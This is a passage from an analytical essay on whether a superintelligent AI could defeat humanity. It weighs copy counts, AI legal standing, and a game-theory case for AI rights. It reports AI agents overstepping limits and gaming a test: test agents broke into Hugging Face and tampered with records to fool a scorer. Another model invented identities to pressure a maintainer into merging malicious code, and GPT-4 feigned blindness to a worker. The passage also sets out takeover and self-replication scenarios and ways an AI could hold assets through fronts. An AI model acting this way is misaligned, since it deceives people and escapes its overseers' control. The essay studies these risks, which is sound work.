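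A reader commenting on Grace's essay argued that if an AI is better than a person, two AIs working together will beat a person working with an AI. The person may even slow the work down. According to The Decoder, human code review has already become the new bottleneck at Anthropic. Human thinking would therefore add little in a contest with a superintelligence, and humanity's strength would depend mostly on the AI systems it could still trust.

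Grace expects trust to affect which systems people use. Nobody can yet reliably check an AI system's goals, so an employer has a reason to choose a person with a weaker tool over a smarter AI agent. This would keep some safer systems in use, though it wouldn't make them a match for a superintelligence.

### How much room is there above human performance?

A system can greatly surpass people only at tasks where people fall well short of the best possible performance. No machine can play noughts and crosses better than a careful adult. Grace thinks forks are already 95 percent as good as they could be. Some very hard tasks also leave little room for improvement. Weather is so chaotic that she doubts an AI could forecast it much further ahead than people can. If politics and markets are equally unpredictable, an elaborate plan for taking over the world would soon go wrong in ways no planner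 could foresee.

People are clearly inefficient at other things. They can hold only a few digits in their heads, so machines were always likely to beat them at arithmetic. Grace says that when she thinks about macroeconomics, she seems to be using her intuitions about water. A mind built for economics might do much better. She guesses that performance far above the human level is possible overall, but considers the question open.

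Vinding uses chess to argue that the best humans may already be fairly close to the top. The Elo system rates players by how they perform against each other. An early beginner has a rating of around 300, the highest human rating ever is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, and estimates put the best possible machine at around 3600. Carlsen's rating is more than 2,500 points above the beginner's but only about 700 below the estimated maximum.

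But a player rated 700 points below their opponent can expect to score less than 2 percent of the available points. The standard Elo formula gives a player rated *d* points below their opponent an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)) points per game, counting a draw as half a point. Carlsen would do about as badly against the perfect machine as a player rated 2180 would do against Carlsen. So a side that has almost reached the limit of human or machine ability can still expect to lose a fight if its opponent is 700 points closer to that limit.

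The possibility of a draw is a better reason for optimism. Vinding reports that when DeepMind's AlphaZero played a hundred games of chess against Stockfish, an older program, it won 28 and drew the other 72. When both players are very strong, the better one often can't force a win. Humanity would be safer if conflict with a superintelligence worked the same way, so that a good enough defence could always hold. The superiority premise requires the opposite, but only in the few activities that would decide the conflict, such as hacking, deception and designing weapons. Limits on improvement in other areas, such as the design of forks, don't weaken the premise.

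Recent results show AI matching skilled people at parts of research, but they are weaker evidence about how far it could surpass them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in 2024 AI systems could reproduce the results of published papers about 20 percent of the time on a test called CORE-Bench, and that they reached the top of the scale fifteen months later. Even a perfect score only means that an AI can repeat what people have already done. The research organisation METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but needed harder tasks to give a more exact figure.

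The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a more direct comparison with people, from an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026. Nine Claude agents worked on an open-ended problem in AI safety, proposing hypotheses, running experiments and sharing what they found. They closed 97 percent of a performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23 percent in a week.

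The difference is large, but the agents worked for more than 800 hours in total, while two people working forty-hour weeks would have put in about 80. The experiment is good evidence that a group of tireless agents can outdo a few people on at least one well-chosen problem, for roughly $18,000 in computing. It is much weaker evidence that each agent thought better than a person. Anthropic also gave the agents their problem, so the experiment didn't test how well they could decide which problems are worth solving.

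### Clever people don't run the world

Grace finds little sign that the cleverest people have most of the power, as they should if intelligence reliably brought it. People with an IQ of 130 can expect to earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Elected politicians are only slightly cleverer than average, and Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in the world. Many people who become very successful through their cleverness are writers or comedians, who use it to impress an audience. Scientists and engineers, who use it to make decisions about the world, less often become rich and famous.

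Money, allies and a reputation for honesty also bring power, and an AI may start without them. The superiority premise requires a clever newcomer to overtake a rival who starts with more money and more friends, which is different from the powerful becoming more powerful. Grace knows of no general reason to think the newcomer would win.

One reply is that people are all about equally clever, so comparing them with each other tells us little about a superintelligence. Grace doubts that human ability varies so little. Computers reached the level of amateur chess players in the 1950s but didn't beat the world champion until 1997. Vinding adds that their computing power grew about a millionfold in that time.

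But a wide range of ability in chess doesn't show that there is a wide range in the skills that bring power. Even a genius has only one body, needs to sleep, and gets a few decades to work. So we can't infer from evidence about clever individuals what a million copies of the cleverest person alive could do if they all wanted the same thing.

### Counting the copies

Holden Karnofsky thinks AI systems could defeat humanity without being smarter than people. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, he asks readers to imagine a huge and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. He thinks people should be just as worried about AI systems with human-like skills if there are enough of them. By "defeat", he means that the systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, so his conclusion covers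 disempowerment as well as extinction.

His estimate of their numbers relies on the fact that training an AI system takes far more computing than running it. Using a framework from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky supposes that training the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computing power used for training could run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, which is about 317 million years, or about 317 million copies for a year each. That many copies would equal roughly 6 percent of the world's five billion people of working age. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, and Karnofsky thinks their numbers could quickly reach billions.

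The division is correct, but the result depends entirely on the two inputs. For the computing needed to run a copy, Karnofsky used a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. He also used a training run ten times larger than her central estimate of what would be possible by 2036, the year he assumes. With her central figures for both, the result falls to about 3.2 million copies. Karnofsky also notes that there would be more than 317 million copies if human-level AI takes more computing to train and arrives later, as Cotra's central forecast implies.

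Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports that around 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any given time in August 2026. That's about ten thousand times fewer than Karnofsky's estimate. But the count covers only one company's use of one platform. It leaves out agents working for customers or other companies, and it isn't a limit on how many the hardware could run.

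A system's strength depends on how much work each copy does as well as on how many copies there are. A copy that works around the clock puts in about four times as many hours as a person with a forty-hour week, and it may also think faster. If a system got through work thirty times as fast as the people facing it, they would have to catch up each day on what would have taken them a month to do.

Multiplying the number of copies by their speed and quality gives a rough measure of cognitive labour, the total amount of thinking work done. A speed of 30 means a copy does thirty hours of a researcher's work in one hour. A quality of 10 means each of those thirty hours is worth ten of an average researcher's. Both values are invented for illustration, and the table assumes the world has ten million researchers.

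| Copies at once | Speed | Quality | Equivalent number of researchers | Compared with the world's researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 1 | 1 | 30,000 | 0.3 percent |
| 30,000 | 30 | 1 | 900,000 | 9 percent |
| 30,000 | 30 | 10 | 9 million | 90 percent |
| 3.2 million | 1 | 1 | 3.2 million | 32 percent |
| 3.2 million | 30 | 10 | 960 million | 96 times as many |
| 317 million | 1 | 1 | 317 million | 32 times as many |

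The number of copies affects the total most. Going from Anthropic's 30,000 agents to Karnofsky's 317 million multiplies the total by about ten thousand, while the speed and quality factors together multiply it by 300. The quality factor is the hardest to interpret. If nobody can solve a problem, adding a million people of the same ability may not help, but one better mind might solve it in a week. The table therefore understates what a superintelligence could do on problems that depend on the ability of the best mind rather than the number of minds.

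It overstates what the system could do on most other projects, because it assumes that twice as much thinking produces twice as much progress. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives a more realistic answer. If thinking takes up a share *p* of a project's time and becomes *n* times faster, the whole project becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*) times faster. If thinking takes 90 percent of the time and people spend the rest waiting for deliveries and experiments, thinking 32 times faster makes the project about eight times faster. Thinking a thousand times faster makes it just under ten times faster, and ten times is the limit. If thinking takes only half the time, the limit is two times.

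Vinding asks how much sooner a team of sped-up digital minds could have had AlphaZero's hardware ready. He doubts that they could have come anywhere close to halving the time, because somebody would still have had to mine, refine and ship the materials and assemble the machines.

Once there are enough copies, a system's strength depends mostly on how much of the work has to wait for the physical world. Stealing passwords or planning a campaign is nearly all thinking, and a large population of copies could quickly surpass humanity at both. Developing a new weapon usually takes materials, machines and a lot of failed tests, so a system without its own laboratories would progress much more slowly than you would expect from the number of copies.

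The calculation also assumes that every copy is on the same side. Karnofsky assumes that the AI systems coordinate against humanity, and leaves the reasons to other essays. Grace points out that much of the new cognitive labour may come from systems with no goals of their own, or may go towards tasks that people assigned. If the copies spend only 1% of their working hours on a takeover, 317 million copies contribute the work of about 3.2 million people to it, and 30,000 copies contribute the work of 300.

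Copies of a single system are the most likely to work together, since they may all want the same thing. But humanity has its own AI systems, which can also be copied. If another developer's AI stayed loyal and ran on equally good hardware, 317 million hostile copies would face as many friendly ones, and the hostile system would need some other advantage to be stronger.

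## What can a system do that starts with no rights, property or body?

In law, a superintelligence starts out as software that a company owns. The company may copy it, rent it out, change its goals or delete it, and any money its work earns goes to the company. It runs on chips that belong to its developer or to a cloud company. It has no body, so to act outside a computer it needs a person's help or someone else's machine.

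*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) describes how badly an AI would fare if it tried to do business for itself. It can't sue, so a customer can take its work and refuse to pay. If the customer does pay, the AI's owner can keep the money. The owner can also forbid the deal, or threaten to delete the AI for making it. If the AI resisted deletion, the government would almost certainly side with the owner.

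Some American states deny AI legal personhood by statute. Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* section, enacted in 2022, rules it out for AI, along with animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026) says the bill's sponsor warned her colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. Superintelligence was apparently not her main concern. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024.

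Tennessee joined them in April 2026. According to a summary by the legislation tracker FastDemocracy, its law excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and "any type of machine" from the state code's definition of "person". Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. The bill's sponsor told a reporter that AI should have no more rights "than a hammer would", according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. AI systems also have no legal rights or duties in states without such a law.

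### Does power depend on permission?

Grace thinks that starting without rights, property or a body could matter more than intelligence. A person's power depends heavily on whether they have a job, get paid, can vote or are president, and other people decide most of that. An AI that knew everything a president knows might still have nobody to follow its orders.

Wages matter most in Grace's argument. People usually turn cleverness into power by selling their work and saving some of what they earn. An AI doesn't need wages to motivate it, so its owner will probably keep the income, and the AI will be no richer after ten years of brilliant work. Grace allows that an AI could still gain a little from its work. For example, an AI that writes advertisements could choose words that sell the product and also slightly help its own cause.

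She imagines a world full of clever AI systems that stay weak because they own nothing, can't vote and are distrusted everywhere. The remaining danger is that they are very persuasive and nobody can stop them from talking, so they might convince people to give them power by saying they are an oppressed minority who suffer.

This is a good reason to doubt that an AI would grow powerful by honest work, but it applies much less to an AI willing to steal or to use its owner's money for its own purposes. A superintelligence would be better at both than the systems Grace had in mind.

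### Getting by without the law

Someone who can't legally own something can still possess it, but can't ask the police to protect it. Silk Road, an online market for illegal drugs that opened in 2011, couldn't take a dishonest dealer to court, so it held each buyer's payment until the goods arrived and let buyers rate the dealers. This was enough to get strangers to trust each other with illegal goods for more than two years. The Islamic State taxed millions of people and sold oil even though no government recognized it.

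Both also show the disadvantages of operating outside the law. When the FBI arrested Silk Road's founder in 2013, it seized about 144,000 bitcoins from him, and a coalition of armies retook the Islamic State's territory. Other outlaws last much longer (the Sicilian Mafia is more than a century old). Lacking legal standing therefore doesn't stop a group from operating, but it makes operating much harder, because the group has to spend a lot of effort on hiding, bribing and threatening that a lawful business can spend on something else.

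Operating outside the law would hinder an AI differently from a criminal. Without a body, it can't carry cash or threaten a debtor in person. But it can copy itself, so shutting down one copy accomplishes little if others are running. Each copy still needs a computer, and the computer's owner may notice a higher electricity bill.

An AI might also get control of resources without breaking away from its owner. Roman law treated slaves as property, yet some slaves ran shops and even banks with money that legally belonged to their masters. A firm could similarly let an AI manage its accounts and place its orders for years, which could give the AI the control that the access premise requires even though it owned nothing.

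A person could also hold assets for the AI. The AI couldn't sue a front man who stole the money, but it could pay him in instalments so that stealing was never worth his while. He wouldn't need to know who he was working for. Salib and Goldstein recount a safety test in which GPT-4, an early OpenAI model, was tasked with hiring a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out robots. When the worker asked why it needed help, GPT-4 pretended to be blind.

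### A company with nobody in it

Companies can own property, make contracts and sue, so an AI in charge of a company would have most of what the law denies to the AI itself. The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in a series of articles, beginning in 2014, that this may already be possible in the United States. In his scheme, a person sets up a limited liability company and signs an agreement under which the company does whatever a certain program decides. The person then resigns as the company's only member, which leaves a legal person with no human in it.

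Many states' laws dissolve a company that has had no members for a set period, often 90 days. Bayern proposed ways around this, such as two companies that each own the other. The lawyer Matthew Scherer, in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), thought that courts would refuse to read the statutes as allowing this. The law professor Lynn LoPucki accepted Bayern's reading in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) and found it alarming. He expected such companies to do best in crime and terrorism. He doubted that governments could suppress them, because they often can't tell who controls a company, and a company can move to a more lenient jurisdiction.

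Scherer may well be right about the courts, but an AI probably wouldn't need to win this argument. A company with one human member who signs whatever the AI drafts would be nearly as useful and would look normal to any judge. The Idaho statute denies personhood to AI but leaves existing kinds of company alone, so it doesn't prevent this. LexisNexis' *AI Industry Looking to Spend Big on State Races Next Year* (2025) reports that a bill in Ohio would also bar AI systems from management jobs and from ownership. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to the tracker Ungovr. Even if it passes, enforcing it against such a company would require someone to find out that the human member was following an AI's instructions.

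### Why both sides attack

Lack of rights could also make a system more dangerous, because a system without rights has no lawful way to get what it wants. Salib and Goldstein argue this with a simple game between humanity and a misaligned AI capable enough to have some chance of winning a fight. Each player can attack the other or ignore it.

People attack by shutting the AI down, retraining it or otherwise stopping it from pursuing its goals, and the AI attacks by stopping people from pursuing theirs. Both sides aim for a permanent victory because an opponent who recovers will hit back. The table lists the AI's payoff first.

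| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI ignores people | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If people ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. So the AI does better by attacking in either case, and the same is true for people. Mutual attack is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither side could do better by changing its own choice. It also has the lowest combined payoff, 2,000 compared with 6,000 if both sides ignore each other. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

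Most people don't want a war with their software, but Salib and Goldstein point out that the AI's owner makes the decision for the human side of the game. A company whose AI shares 40 percent of its goals would rather have one that shares 80 percent, so it replaces the old one, as software firms do all the time. The company gets all the benefit, while everyone on Earth shares the risk that the old AI retaliates.

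Only the order of the payoffs matters, and that order depends on how much a side gains from a surprise attack. If the attack were worth only 2,500 instead of 5,000, because the fighting destroyed more of what the winner wanted, each side would prefer to leave a peaceful opponent alone, and peace would also be an equilibrium. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games could fit the situation. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

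The game also doesn't distinguish between killing people and disempowering them. The AI earns its 5,000 by making sure nobody can interfere with it, and people who are alive but powerless can't interfere. So the argument supports a motive for takeover, but it would need a further premise to support a motive for extinction.

### Threats and promises that don't work

Threatening punishment won't deter an AI that already expects its owner to delete it, because it has nothing more to lose.

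A second response is to promise not to delete the AI. Suppose that people must respect a few basic rights but may still make the AI work for them nearly all the time. Salib and Goldstein model this by giving an obedient AI a payoff of 1,500 and the people who exploit it 3,500. The AI now prefers obeying to fighting, which would give it 1,000, and people prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone, which would give them 3,000, so neither side attacks.

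This peace is fragile. The 1,500 and the 3,500 are shares of the 5,000 that people would have gained by attacking an AI that didn't fight back. If that gain were 3,999, no split would keep the peace, because the AI needs more than 1,000 to obey and people need more than 3,000 to go on exploiting it.

The AI will also find the promise hard to believe, because everything people give it comes out of their own share. They will be tempted to take it back, especially if they expect the AI to become stronger and think this is their last chance to win.

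### What trade is meant to change

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs different rights, ones that companies already have: to make contracts, own property, and sue people who harm them. An AI could then sell a vaccine design and buy computing time with the money. Property rights would stop the AI's owner from confiscating the payment. The right to sue would stop people from getting better terms by threatening to destroy the AI.

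A contract not to attack each other would be worthless, because an attack by either side would leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce small trades. Suppose that an honest trade gives each side 3. Without courts, someone who cheats an honest partner gets 5 and the partner gets nothing, and if both cheat they get 1 each. Each side therefore does better by cheating, whatever the other does. If a court makes a side that cheats an honest partner pay compensation, so that both end up with 2, each side does better by being honest. It gets 3 instead of 2 if the other is honest, and 2 instead of 1 if the other cheats.

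A gain of 3 is tiny beside the 5,000 from a surprise attack, but trades can be repeated and the attack can't. After 1,667 trades each side has earned 5,001. If both sides expect to trade for longer than that, the game looks like this:

| | People attack | People trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI trades | 0, 5,000 | Over 5,000, over 5,000 |

Trade is now an equilibrium, but so is mutual attack, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether each side trusts the other not to attack. Suppose that a long period of trade is worth 6,000 to the AI, but that trading is worth nothing if people attack. Attacking is worth 5,000 if people don't attack and 1,000 if they do. If the AI thinks there is a 40 percent chance that people will attack, it trades, because trading is worth 0.6 × 6,000 = 3,600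 on average and attacking is worth 0.4 × 1,000 + 0.6 × 5,000 = 3,400. At 60 percent it attacks, because trading is worth 2,400 and attacking 2,600. Salib and Goldstein want people to grant rights while AI systems are still weak, partly because giving up something valuable to someone who can't yet hurt you is good evidence that you mean it.

The paper leaves out discounting (giving less weight to later gains) and adds that including it would generally just mean more trades. That is true only up to a point. If each trade has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the last, because people might repeal the law or run out of things to sell, the AI can expect about 1,000 trades, worth 3,000 in total, and would do better to attack. With these numbers, trade is the better choice only if the chance of it ending stays below 0.06 percent per trade. Whether that is hard to achieve depends on how quickly the trades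 happen, which can't be worked out from the model.

The timing of an attack causes more trouble for Salib and Goldstein's argument, which treats an attacker's total payoff as fixed, no matter how much the attacker earned beforehand. In the three-round example in their appendix, each honest trade is worth 4 and a surprise attack is worth 10 in total, so three trades beat an attack by 12 to 10. But an AI that traded twice, kept the 8 it had earned and then took 10 by force would have 18.

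They do say that cooperation requires a game with no fixed last round, but a system that is growing stronger may see a last round coming. It can trade honestly until the year it expects to be able to win, and until then people would see no difference from lasting peace.

Evidence from human affairs gives the proposal some support. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less violence between Hindus and Muslims today in Indian cities where the two groups have a long history of trade. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But in both cases the two sides were roughly equal in ability, and neither could expect to become a thousand times more capable than the other within a decade.

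### What would people have to sell?

The AI will keep trading with people only if they have something it wants. At first, people own nearly everything, including the computers. Once the AI has acquired these things, people can offer only their work, which a superintelligence could do better.

Salib and Goldstein answer with comparative advantage, the principle that it can be worth hiring someone who is worse than you at a job. They imagine a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant needs an hour and charges $300. The lawyer should still hire the accountant, because half an hour of her time is worth $500.

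Salib and Goldstein's AI example is a system that wants only to find prime numbers. If it is short of chips, using them to steer repair robots would leave fewer for finding primes, so it might pay people to look after the servers. People don't need advanced chips to live, so employing them uses little of what the AI values. But if the AI is short of energy, it is competing for something people need to live, and Salib and Goldstein expect it to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

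Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that anyone can live on what the AI is willing to pay. Horses could still pull carts after the invention of the lorry, but a horse's work was often no longer worth its feed. Trade would keep people alive only if their work were worth more to the AI than the land and energy they use. That is uncertain, and less likely if cheap robots can do the same jobs.

### Do rights arm the system?

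An AI that can earn and save money can also buy chips, weapons and political influence. According to Grace, the lack of wages is one of the main constraints on such systems, and this proposal would remove it.

Salib and Goldstein respond to this objection by dividing AI systems by strength. Humans can easily control a weak system whether or not it has rights. A system that can reliably overpower humanity gains nothing from rights, and in that case, they write, "We are dead either way." Rights matter only for systems in between. They argue that a fight with such a system is practically certain without rights, so granting rights can only prevent or delay it. They concede that a delay could be fatal if the AI uses its earnings to become unbeatable in the meantime.

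To prevent that, they would attach duties to the rights. An AI would not be allowed to improve its own abilities without human oversight, or to buy weapons or political influence, and it might have to keep records of how it used its computers. Fines would deter the AI because it would then have money to lose. They would also deny it the right to copy itself freely. People could also make an attack less attractive to an AI, for example by preparing to cripple advanced chip production if humans were about to lose.

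The argument's weak point is its claim that a fight is practically certain without rights, which comes from the payoffs in the first table. If peace without rights is also stable, as in the version where a surprise attack earned only 2,500, granting rights gives the AI money and removes a smaller danger than Salib and Goldstein suppose. Enforcing the duties also requires catching a system that breaks them, and a superintelligence would be unusually good at hiding what it bought.

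They reply to some of this by pointing out that law already gives the same rights to corporations, which also have goals. Grace notes that corporations seek power, can do far more than any individual and have goals that don't match humanity's, yet few people think they will end the world. She accepts that this may be because corporations are made of people, who can restrain them. An AI with a corporation's rights would lack that safeguard.

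The other objection is that a system strong enough to win a war has no use for rights. Salib and Goldstein think the system would have to be very strong for this to be true. In one of their examples, a war destroys 20 percent of the world's resources and each side has an even chance of winning what is left. Each side would then get, on average, 40 percent of the original resources by fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more than 40 percent.

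The same calculation works for much more lopsided wars. If the AI has a 99 percent chance of winning and the war destroys only 1 percent of resources, fighting gets it about 98 percent of the total on average. People could offer it slightly more than that and keep nearly 2 percent. Everyone might be able to live on that share, but they would have almost no say in the future. The calculation also depends on the AI trusting people not to use their 2 percent to build a rival.

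### Law instead of shared values

Hanson made an older case for relying on law in the blog post *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). He asked readers to imagine choosing a foreign country to retire to. They would look for low prices, friends and a place where they were unlikely to be robbed, rather than study surveys of the inhabitants' values. He thought people should judge future robots the same way. If the robots are far more capable than people, people will have little work to offer, but they can live on what they already own as long as the robots respect property. The robots will also need some law to keep the peace among themselves, and if the same law covers people, people could tolerate a wide range of robot values.

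Humans who lived off their property, as retired people do, wouldn't need jobs, so they could get by even if human labour lost its value. But they would depend on the AI systems applying the same law to everybody. The systems would have some reason to do so, since one that helps rob the weakest owners might later become the weakest owner itself. However, human legal systems have often protected some people's property and not others' while remaining stable. Colonial courts, for example, protected settlers' farms against other settlers while governments took land from the people who already lived there.

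Hanson's argument also requires a society of AI systems with different goals. A single superintelligence, or a million copies with the same goals, would have no internal disputes for the law to settle. The argument is therefore least useful in the scenario that Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe, in which one system gets far ahead of all the others.

### The effect on access and motive

A superintelligence with no legal standing has difficulty gaining power slowly and openly. It can't save its wages, and anything it accumulates in secret can be confiscated if discovered. This weakens the access premise only moderately, because people may give it control of their property and it can work through fronts. Lacking legal standing may also strengthen the motive premise, since the system can't secure its goals lawfully and its owner is free to delete it at any time.

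Someone who argues for extinction should be careful about fully relying on both the claim that a system could get the means to attack and the claim that it would have nothing to lose by attacking. A system that grew rich under the protection of the courts would have something to lose, while one with nothing to lose would find it harder to get the means. The two claims fit together best if the system gains its resources first and peace becomes less valuable to it later, for instance when robots replace the last workers it was paying. Even then, fear of deletion would give the system a reason to disarm the people who could delete it, but not to attack people who have never had access to its servers, such as those in a fishing village.

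## How could such a system come to control money, machines and people?

A system that can't legally own anything could still take resources without permission, persuade people to help it, or manage assets on behalf of their owners. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so the evidence about each of these routes comes from much weaker systems. Their successes are more informative than their failures, because a stronger system might succeed where a weaker one failed. If a weak system can break into a company, a stronger one presumably could too, unless defences improve faster than the systems do.

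### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of them ran on an internal research model, and they had fewer safeguards than usual.

The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well agents can exploit flaws in software. Each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use it to retrieve hidden data. The test's creators estimate that this is impossible for 30 to 40 percent of the programs. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat.

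OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other. But METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to exchange messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 agents joined the attack.

The agents organised themselves quickly. One sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the message board while it was active. Others took charge of particular jobs, vetoed each other's plans, and began signing messages to prevent impersonation. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the rest. Agents about to finish often passed on what they knew, so a project could continue after the agents that started it had stopped running. But the organisation was far from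 perfect. One agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when nobody replied.

At the end of July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for the answers to their test. METR later found that, within hours of first making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers. Most joined the attack to learn how an automatic scorer worked, in case it checked how they had got them. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 gave this as a reason. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers on the first night without the attack.

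Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One refused to take part. Another considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, worried that this would be manipulative, and asked the other agents for consent. METR describes this as a case of ethical constraints stopping the agents from manipulating people. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive humans, although they tampered with records to fool the scorer. A misaligned superintelligence might not have these ethical constraints.

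This is strong evidence that AI systems can work together in large numbers and take over machines that belong to someone else, but weak evidence that they could keep them. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, two days after the main attack began, though the agents then compromised more of OpenAI's own systems. The agents were trying to pass a test, not carrying out a plan against humanity. METR did not investigate whether they would have been willing to do something worse.

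Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, is more alarmed. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she writes that, compared with the cheating seen six months earlier, the incident feels more than halfway to a full takeover. She describes how the rest might happen. Agents set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, bring newer models into it and weaken the company's monitoring. The company keeps giving its AI systems more work, until the hidden group controls both the company and the development of future AI. By then, governments and armies may also depend on the company's AI systems.

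Cotra thinks agents will probably be capable of the first step within six months. One commenter listed ways a takeover might then be completed, from nanotechnology to a robot coup, and thought most wouldn't be available so soon. Another replied that she was predicting a hidden operation in six months, not a takeover. Cotra concedes that the agents in July weren't trying very hard to be stealthy or to carry out a long-term plan. Her "more than halfway" is an impression rather than a measurement, and the remaining steps are quite different from breaking into a server. In most of them, the company gives the agents power because it finds them useful.

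### The maintainer who refused

Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had its own incident. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise by seven models. AISI deliberately gave the models internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour.

In 10 of the runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

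In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm from any of the 19 actions, but said that several attempts came close to succeeding and that only human vigilance had stopped them.

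AISI can't yet say when Mythos 5 knew that its actions were real and when it thought it was in a fictional test. Some agents had also received faulty instructions that made them think the task had no legitimate solution. But others misbehaved even though they had everything they needed to solve it properly.

The refusal is good evidence that an alert person can stop today's systems, but it offers little reassurance about a superintelligence, which would write more convincing code and invent more convincing fake people. Even a weak system could try again with someone else. If each maintainer independently had a 95 percent chance of refusing, an agent that approached 50 of them would have a 92 percent chance of getting at least one approval. However, each attempt would also give people another chance to notice a pattern.

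### Living on stolen computers

A system that had broken away from its owner would need its own computers to keep control of anything. AISI tested some of the necessary skills in RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks published in 2025. The tasks cover obtaining a model's files, renting or otherwise acquiring computing power, earning money, and continuing to run once installed. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could do many of the separate tasks, but the models had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would keep running.

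AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, said that two newer models had succeeded at more than 60 percent of its self-replication tests, but judged that an attempt was unlikely to succeed in real conditions. The tests used simplified environments and measured each step separately. If success at one step had no effect on the others, a model that completed each of six steps 80 percent of the time would complete all six only about 26 percent of the time. It would then have to keep paying for its computers or stay hidden on someone else's.

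The models in these tests are now old, and newer ones probably do better. But neither the tests nor the two incidents in July involved a system that supported itself for months while people were looking for it.

### How persuasive is AI?

A system that can't break into a building or repair a power line can ask a person to do it. The research organisation RAND counts the ability to persuade or deceive people among the things an AI would need to cause extinction.

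*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the main experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat with an AI or a human, and rated their agreement again. The chats typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

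The researchers, from AISI, Oxford and other universities, tried to help the human debaters compete with the AI by letting them choose the topics, paying them to do research, and offering prizes of up to £1,000. The table lists how far each group moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further the AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
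|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 16 hours of paid research | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. They improved by about one point, which could have been chance. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to humans, depending on the group.

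The AI seems to have won mainly by writing more. Its average reply was 294 words long and arrived almost immediately, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, even if some of the claims were false, and people were bad at noticing when a partner had made things up.

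In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. People who talked to the AI gave 21 pence more on average than the control group, and people who talked to professional canvassers for the charity gave about 7 pence more than the control group.

Most of the persuasive effect wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. When people made a new decision about donating, roughly four and a half months after their first, having talked to the AI had no detectable effect on it.

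### From a changed opinion to an accomplice

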